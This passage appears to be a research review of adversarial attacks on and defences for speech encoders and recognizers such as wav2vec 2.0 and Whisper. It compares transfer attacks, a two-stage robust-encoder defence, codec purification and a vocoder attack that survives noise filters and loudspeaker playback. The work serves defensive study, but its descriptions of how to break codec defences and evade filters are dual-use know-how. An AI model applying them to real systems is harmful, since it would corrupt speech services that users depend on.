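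Olivier and Raj's earlier study shows how much it matters whether two recognizers share an encoder. Perturbations computed at 25 dB on a wav2vec 2.0 Base recognizer fine-tuned on 100 hours of speech gave another recognizer, fine-tuned from the same encoder on 960 hours, a WER of 84%. The comparable figures between separately trained recognizers without self-supervised pretraining were 14% and 34%. The attack on the Base encoder alone also did little to wav2vec 2.0 Large, whose WER was 10% at 20 dB. A company could pick the top model in the benchmark and still be exposed to attacks from anyone who downloads the same public encoder.

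Whisper isn't safer than wav2vec 2.0 when a private model is attacked using the public model it was fine-tuned from. Nafez and colleagues found that such attacks caused similarly high word error rates in both. Liao and colleagues also used Whisper Small to make audio with altered features that transferred to Whisper Tiny and Whisper Large. But perturbations computed on one model family mostly fail on the other.

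The table sets out which family did better against each kind of attacker, and how much confidence the evidence deserves.

| What the attacker has or wants | Which family did better | Study | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights, and English speech to disrupt | wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT | *Speech Robust Bench*; Prescott and colleagues | Not very. Both attacked these models only through the CTC loss, and wav2vec 2.0 Large and Whisper Large-v2 tied on LibriSpeech. |
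| The weights, and Spanish speech to disrupt | Whisper, among accurate recognizers | *Speech Robust Bench* | Not very. It rests on one pair of models and a gap of six points. |
| The weights and a stronger PGD, at 27 dB | Neither | Nafez and colleagues | Fairly sure that both fail, in the three languages tested. |
| The weights, and a sentence to plant | Multilingual Whisper, slightly | Olivier and Raj on wav2vec 2.0; Olivier and Raj on Whisper | Not very. The attacks differed, and the Whisper test used 17 recordings. |
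| One perturbation for every recording | Whisper and MMS-1B | *Speech Robust Bench* | Moderately, if the operator sets Whisper's language. An attack on language detection did far more damage. |
| Only a model from the other family | Each resists the other's noise | Xie and colleagues; Liao and colleagues | Moderately. The tests covered few models, and altered features did transfer from Whisper. |
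| The public model behind a private one | Neither | Nafez and colleagues | Fairly sure, for models fine-tuned without a defence. |

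## Making an encoder robust before its tasks are known

Neither wav2vec 2.0 nor Whisper withstands an attacker who has its weights, so choosing one family over the other is not a defence. Adversarial training helps but takes a lot of compute, and a company with ten tasks on one encoder would have to repeat it for each task and then run ten different encoders. Mousavi and colleagues instead train the encoder once to resist attack, using unlabelled speech, before its tasks are chosen.

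### Where the frozen encoders start

They began with the Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. They froze each encoder and trained a layer fusion and a linear head for four tasks: spotting spoken keywords, classifying the intent of a command, identifying the speaker, and recognizing one of four emotions. The attacker has access to the encoder, the fusion weights and the head, and may add a perturbation at an SNR of 30 dB. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

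| Encoder | Keywords | Intents | Speakers | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 95.2% / 5.5% | 94.1% / 2.7% | 87.6% / 0.5% | 67.5% / 0.8% |
| HuBERT Large | 94.2% / 5.9% | 97.0% / 4.6% | 90.6% / 0.7% | 68.9% / 0.9% |
| WavLM Large | 96.1% / 7.5% | 96.7% / 3.1% | 94.3% / 0.8% | 71.2% / 1.3% |

Guessing at random among four emotions would be right about a quarter of the time. The attacked systems do far worse because the attacker steers each recording towards a wrong answer. WavLM's pretraining on noisy mixtures gives it no real advantage here.

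### When a prediction survives

A linear head divides the space of features into regions, one for each answer, with flat boundaries between them. If a recording's fused features z(x) lie at a distance of 0.5 from the nearest boundary, a perturbation that moves them by 0.4 can't change the answer, whatever the direction. In general, the prediction survives if

‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖ < m(x)

where the left side is the movement that the perturbation causes and m(x), the margin, is the distance to the nearest boundary. The distance m_j(x) to the boundary with a rival answer j is the correct answer's lead in score over j, divided by ‖w_y − w_j‖, where w_y and w_j are the head's weights for the two answers. The margin m(x) is the smallest of these distances over all rivals.

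This partly explains why the tasks differ so much. For a speaker identifier to be robust, each recording must lie far from a separate boundary for every other speaker the model can identify. An emotion classifier has only three alternatives to each answer, but its modest clean accuracy suggests that many recordings lie close to a boundary before any attack.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because features can also move parallel to a boundary. It also gives no guarantee in practice, because applying it requires knowing the largest movement that any permitted perturbation can cause, and gradient attacks only approximate that. Mousavi and colleagues therefore use movement and margin to diagnose what a defence does, and measure robustness by attacking the system. Separating movement from margin is still useful for design, because a defender can reduce the movement by training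 the encoder in advance and widen the margin later, when the head exists.

### Why stabilizing the last layer is not enough

An obvious defence is to train the encoder so that its final output barely changes under attack. FARE, a 2024 method, does this for the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The fine-tuning method of Nafez and colleagues includes a feature term of the same form. This approach suits a speech recognizer whose letter layer takes only the encoder's final output as input.

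A SUPERB-style head may read any layer. Let q_ℓ be the output of layer ℓ, averaged over time and rescaled to a common size, and let Δq_ℓ be its change under attack. The fused features are the average of the q_ℓ under the head's layer weights α_ℓ, so

‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖ = ‖Σ α_ℓ Δq_ℓ‖ ≤ Σ α_ℓ ‖Δq_ℓ‖ ≤ max over ℓ of ‖Δq_ℓ‖

The last step holds because a weighted average can't exceed its largest member. If no layer moves by more than some amount, the fused features can't either, whatever the weights. Limiting the last layer alone guarantees this only for a head that puts all its weight on that layer.

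Suppose training has reduced the last layer's movement to 0.1 while a middle layer still moves by 2. If a head uses only the last layer, its input moves by 0.1, but if it weights the two layers equally, its input moves by at least 0.95, almost ten times as much.

Mousavi and colleagues tested their method with only the last layer in the objective. Across the three encoders and four tasks, this version's robust accuracy was 21.7 points lower than with all layers, and it also lost slightly more clean accuracy. On intent classification with wav2vec 2.0, it drifted less at the final layer than two versions that covered every layer, but more than both at most of the earlier layers.

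### Training every layer to hold still

The stabilization stage measures the drift of each layer relative to that layer's normal scale:

d_ℓ = (1 / (T · D · σ_ℓ²)) · Σₜ ‖h_ℓ,ₜ(x + δ) − h_ℓ,ₜ(x)‖²

Here T is the number of frames, D is the number of features per frame, and σ_ℓ² is the average squared feature value at layer ℓ in the original encoder. A drift of 0.04 means the features moved by a fifth of their usual size. The scales stay fixed during training, so the encoder can't reduce its measured drift by inflating them.

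Nobody knows yet which layers the future tasks will use, so the objective concentrates on the worst ones. It combines the L layers with a smooth version of the maximum:

S(d) = (1/β) · ln[ (1/L) · Σ exp(β d_ℓ) ], with β = 30

The gradient weights each layer in proportion to exp(30 d_ℓ). A layer whose drift is 0.4 larger than another's gets about 160,000 times the weight, while one whose drift is 0.04 larger gets 3.3 times the weight. Training therefore reduces drift mainly in the worst layers at first, and weights the layers more evenly once the drifts are small. For an encoder with 24 layers, S is at most 0.11 below the true maximum.

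Low drift alone is easy to achieve, because an encoder that produces the same features for every recording has none. The full objective therefore contains an anchor, A(x), which is the average drift over all layers between the new encoder's clean features and the original encoder's:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of S(d) + 0.2 · A(x) ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum with ten steps at 30 dB. Mousavi and colleagues trained for three passes over 100 hours of Common Voice recordings, without transcripts. None of the four tasks uses Common Voice data, so any gain had to carry over to different recordings.

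They also trained versions of the stage with parts missing. The table shows the results on wav2vec 2.0, averaged over the four tasks and compared with the untreated encoder.

| Training objective | Movement | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only, with anchor | −37.5% | −3.0 points | +22.6 points |
| All layers equally, with anchor | −72.9% | −2.2 points | +39.3 points |
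| Worst layers, no anchor | −93.2% | −20.8 points | +13.5 points |
| Worst layers, with anchor | −81.8% | −2.1 points | +43.8 points |

Removing the anchor reduced representation drift the most but ruined the encoder. If training shrinks all the features by half, the drift halves, but so do the distances between recordings of different classes, so an attacker needs less drift to cross a boundary. Choosing the version with the least drift would have selected the worst of the three that cover every layer.

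Most of the improvement came from including all the layers. Concentrating on the worst layers added another 4.5 points, but this gain is less certain because each row comes from a single run of the stabilization stage.

### Widening the margin without attacks

For each new task, a developer freezes the stabilized encoder and trains the layer weights and the head on clean labelled audio. Ordinary cross-entropy training doesn't control the margin directly. Multiplying all the head's weights by ten raises the predicted probability of every correct answer and lowers the loss, but it doesn't move the boundaries. The distance m_j stays the same because its numerator and denominator grow by the same factor.

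The margin stage therefore adds the distance itself to the loss. It keeps the encoder and the layer weights fixed, and updates only the head to minimize

L_CE − 2 · m_τ(x), where m_τ(x) = −τ · ln Σ exp(−m_j(x) / τ)

The sum runs over all rivals, and m_τ is a smooth approximation of the smallest distance. The developer needs no adversarial examples and can choose the settings on clean validation data. On average over all encoders and tasks, this stage raised robust accuracy by 4.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points.

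The smooth margin m_τ beat the exact minimum by 2.5 points on wav2vec 2.0, possibly because it only loosely approximates a minimum. With τ = 0.1 and four emotions, m_τ can lie up to 0.11 below the true margin, while the two stages together raised the margin of recordings near the boundaries by only about 0.013. If the margins themselves are that small, m_τ behaves more like an average distance to all the boundaries, and the head learns from every rival emotion at once.

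### What the two stages buy

The complete method raised robust accuracy by 50.4 points on average across the three encoders and four tasks, and lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points. The table compares it with the alternatives on wav2vec 2.0, and each cell again gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Method | Keywords | Intents | Speakers | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 95.2% / 5.5% | 94.1% / 2.7% | 87.6% / 0.5% | 67.5% / 0.8% |
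| FARE-style training | 91.7% / 39.7% | 90.5% / 36.8% | 83.9% / 16.0% | 64.9% / 9.7% |
| Stabilization stage | 93.7% / 62.2% | 92.8% / 61.0% | 84.4% / 34.8% | 65.2% / 26.5% |
| Both stages | 92.3% / 67.4% | 91.6% / 66.7% | 83.6% / 37.7% | 64.0% / 29.6% |
| Both stages, then adversarial training of the head | 90.4% / 71.8% | 89.4% / 69.0% | 81.5% / 39.8% | 62.1% / 31.8% |
| Adversarial training of encoder and head for each task | 91.0% / 82.9% | 90.8% / 77.5% | 82.1% / 53.0% | 62.6% / 38.7% |

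The gain is large on keywords and intents, where the defended system keeps about three quarters of its correct answers under attack. It is much less impressive on the other two tasks. A classifier that always named the most common of four emotions would be right at least 25% of the time, with or without an attack. The defended wav2vec 2.0 reaches 29.6%, HuBERT 32.7% and WavLM 34.0%. An emotion recognizer at that level is barely usable under attack, even though its robust accuracy rose by more than 28 points.

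If all errors matter equally, the average gain in robust accuracy outweighs the average loss in clean accuracy once attackers alter more than about 6% of the recordings. Each further step loses more clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained. Adding adversarial training of the head to both stages gained 2.7 points of robust accuracy and lost 2.1 points of clean accuracy, a much worse ratio than for either stage.

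The evaluation is stronger than most in this field because a recording counted as correct only if it survived all four attacks. By that measure, robust accuracy on wav2vec 2.0 averaged 50.4%, compared with 64.4% against the attack that only maximizes the movement. On intents, the gap was 18 points (66.7% versus 84.6%). Testing with only the movement attack would therefore have overstated the robustness of a defence designed to limit movement.

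### The cost from the second task on

Mousavi and colleagues measured computing time on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The stabilization stage took 18.9 hours per encoder and the margin stage 0.37 hours per task, while full adversarial training took 10.7 hours per task. For n tasks, the two stages together take 18.9 + 0.37n hours, and full adversarial training takes 10.7n hours.

| Tasks | Both stages | Full adversarial training of each task |
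|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3 hours | 10.7 hours |
| 2 | 19.6 hours | 21.4 hours |
| 4 | 20.4 hours | 42.8 hours |
| 10 | 22.6 hours | 107 hours |

The two-stage method takes less training time from the second task on, but full adversarial training reached a higher average robust accuracy on wav2vec 2.0 (63.0%, compared with 50.4%), and its clean accuracy was only 1.3 points lower. A company with one important classifier should probably spend the 10.7 hours on full adversarial training.

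For several tasks, the compute needed to run the system may matter more than the compute needed to train it. Full adversarial training produces a separate encoder for each task, so a service with four heads would have to pass every recording through four networks of 317 million parameters each, while a shared robust encoder needs only one pass. If someone publishes such an encoder, everyone else can skip the 18.9 hours. Publishing it wouldn't undermine the defence as tested, because the attacker in those tests already has the weights.

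### Limits of the evidence

All four tasks classify a whole recording, and their heads average the features over time. Speech recognition might not benefit as much, because the drift formula also averages over frames. A ten-second recording with 500 frames can have a low drift even if one frame moves about 22 times as far as the typical frame. This barely affects a head that averages over time, but a speech recognizer uses each frame and could get that word wrong.

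The training and main test perturbations had the same form and the same 30 dB SNR limit. Mousavi and colleagues also tried limits from 24 to 36 dB on wav2vec 2.0, and the methods ranked the same. They didn't test targeted attacks, sound played through a loudspeaker, or changes to the audio that an SNR limit excludes.

The reported uncertainty is also too small. The spread of about half a point to one and a half points comes from training the heads three times with different random seeds on the same stabilized encoder, so it leaves out variation in the stabilization stage. The three encoders gained similar amounts (48.0, 51.0 and 52.1 points), which makes a lucky run unlikely, but a developer who repeats the training could still get an encoder that is a few points better or worse.

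### Adversarial fine-tuning for one known task

For recognition, the nearest alternative is the method in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning on Speech Foundation Model with Vulnerable Attention Consistency Regularization* (Wang, Wu and Liu, 2026), which is designed for a developer who knows the task and can update the whole model. Wang, Wu and Liu are concerned about losing clean accuracy. Developers may tolerate a large loss in a small model they trained themselves, but people choose a large pretrained model for its accuracy.

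They first compare the model's representations with the similarity measure CKA to find the layers most vulnerable to attack. Then they fine-tune on adversarial examples with two additional loss terms. One penalizes differences between clean and attacked audio in the attention weights, which determine how much each frame draws on every other frame. The other rewards similar features for clean and attacked audio. Restricting these terms to the vulnerable layers should leave the rest of the model freer to keep what it learned in pretraining.

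The idea resembles the worst-layer weighting of Mousavi and colleagues, but here the developer picks the layers for a specific task and has to repeat the work for each new one. Wang, Wu and Liu tested it almost entirely on Whisper with LibriSpeech, so it is promising for wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT recognizers, but there is no evidence yet that it works on them.

### Cleaning the audio with a neural codec

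A developer who can't retrain anything may prefer to clean the audio before it reaches the model. Adding random noise is one way to do this, but tests on Whisper showed that it considerably reduces accuracy on unattacked audio. A detector based on intrinsic dimensionality flags suspicious recordings but doesn't clean them. Prescott and colleagues tested cleaning the audio with neural codecs that run at a few thousand bits per second.

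These codecs round in several steps. An encoder turns the audio into vectors, and a first codebook replaces each vector with its nearest entry. Each later codebook rounds what the previous ones left over. With single numbers instead of vectors, a codec might store 0.737 as 0.7 + 0.04 − 0.003. Using few codebooks discards fine detail, which might include the perturbation, but also damages the speech. Using many preserves both the speech and the perturbation.

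They tried three such codecs (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi) and two conventional ones (MP3 and Opus) in front of Whisper Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base. The plain attack in the table does not account for the codec and may change each sample by at most 0.001, on audio with a peak of 1. The adaptive attack accounts for the codec and may change each sample by up to 0.005. For the models without a codec, the table shows the plain attack at both limits.

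| Codec | Whisper, plain, 0.001 | Whisper, adaptive, 0.005 | wav2vec 2.0, plain, 0.001 | wav2vec 2.0, adaptive, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 76.8% | 10.1% | 17.4% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% | 17.5% | 21.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 7.1% | 5.7% | 6.9% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 7.0% | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 7.0% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

The results, in which neural codecs almost solve the problem while MP3 and Opus make wav2vec 2.0 worse than no codec at all, can't be taken at face value. The attacker who accounted for the codec had five times the amplitude, yet did less damage to Whisper through every neural codec than the attacker who ignored it. That can't reflect real robustness, because the stronger attacker could have reused the weaker one's perturbations. The stronger attack must have failed to optimize.

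It computed its gradients as if the codec changed nothing, so it ignored which entries the codec picks, and those choices decide what the recognizer hears. Prescott and colleagues replaced the hard choice, during the attack only, with a weighted average of all entries e_j in the codebook:

w_j = exp(−‖r − e_j‖² / τ) / Σ_k exp(−‖r − e_k‖² / τ)

Here r is the vector to be rounded. With a small τ, almost all the weight falls on the nearest entry, as in the real codec. They lowered τ from about 1 to 0.1 during the attack to bring the approximation closer to the real codec, then tested the finished perturbations on the unmodified codec.

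This attack made much more progress on its objective and generally caused the most errors of the three, especially with few or a moderate number of codebooks. A moderate number of codebooks looked best under the plain attack, but under the smooth one, adding codebooks often lowered the WER or made no difference. DAC with Whisper was an exception. A developer who tuned the codec against a plain attack could therefore have chosen a setting that an informed attacker breaks more easily.

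Even the smooth attack is not the worst case, because Prescott and colleagues used the same τ schedule for every codec. A stronger test on wav2vec 2.0 would push the encoder's features apart through the smooth codec instead of raising the CTC loss.

### An attack that a noise filter does not remove

Cleaning methods rely on the attack being noise added to the speech. Liao and colleagues instead alter a recording's WavLM features slightly and rebuild the speech from them with a neural vocoder. The same method defeated adversarially trained Whisper models. To keep the speech natural, they penalize features that jump from frame to frame and excess energy above 6 kHz. The attack takes 50 steps, or about ten seconds per recording on one GPU.

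They tested it against several cleaning methods on LibriSpeech. The low-pass filter removes high frequencies, WaveGuard transforms the audio and reconstructs it, and AudioPure uses a diffusion model to remove the perturbation. VMI-FGSM is a waveform attack designed to transfer between models. They generated all the perturbations using the undefended Whisper Small, and the table shows that model's WER.

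| Audio | No cleaning | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.8% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 16.3% | 15.5% | 8.4% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 42.0% | 55.4% | 42.4% |
| Altered features | 75.4% | 68.4% | 57.0% | 70.9% |

AudioPure reduces the damage from PGD to almost nothing but barely affects the altered features. VMI-FGSM, an ordinary waveform attack, does nearly as well as the new attack against WaveGuard. It also gave the adversarially trained Whisper models a WER of 30 to 39%, about four times their WER under PGD. Some of the apparent success of these defences comes from testing them with PGD.

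None of the attacks in the table took the cleaning into account, so the figures show only what an attacker unaware of it can do. The altered features still get through because the vocoder produces new speech, leaving no separate layer of noise for a filter to remove.

The method also works on Mandarin, where the character error rate stayed between 70 and 72% after the same three cleaning methods. One control looks wrong, so AudioPure's effect on clean Mandarin is unclear. Liao and colleagues report 27.7% errors on clean Mandarin after AudioPure, but only 6.0% on recordings under another attack.

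Cleaning the altered recordings sometimes made self-supervised recognizers less accurate. A wav2vec 2.0 recognizer had a WER of 42.1% on these recordings without cleaning and 48.2% after the low-pass filter. A HuBERT recognizer's WER stayed above 30% under every defence tested. The attacker had used neither recognizer.

Ten volunteers each compared 100 pairs of clean and altered recordings and heard no difference in 86% of the comparisons. When they heard altered recordings alone, they found no significant distortion in 92% of cases. The attack also worked when played through a loudspeaker, where many waveform attacks fail. In a small test with 100 utterances from three speakers, played in a room and recorded on smartphones, the WER was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for clean recordings played and recorded the same way.

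The stabilized encoders of Mousavi and colleagues have not been tested against this kind of attack. Their training limits how far the features move under a perturbation 30 dB below the speech, but a vocoder can change the waveform by much more than that without changing what a listener hears. A direct test would compute altered features against a stabilized encoder and its head, rebuild the audio from those features, and measure accuracy on it.
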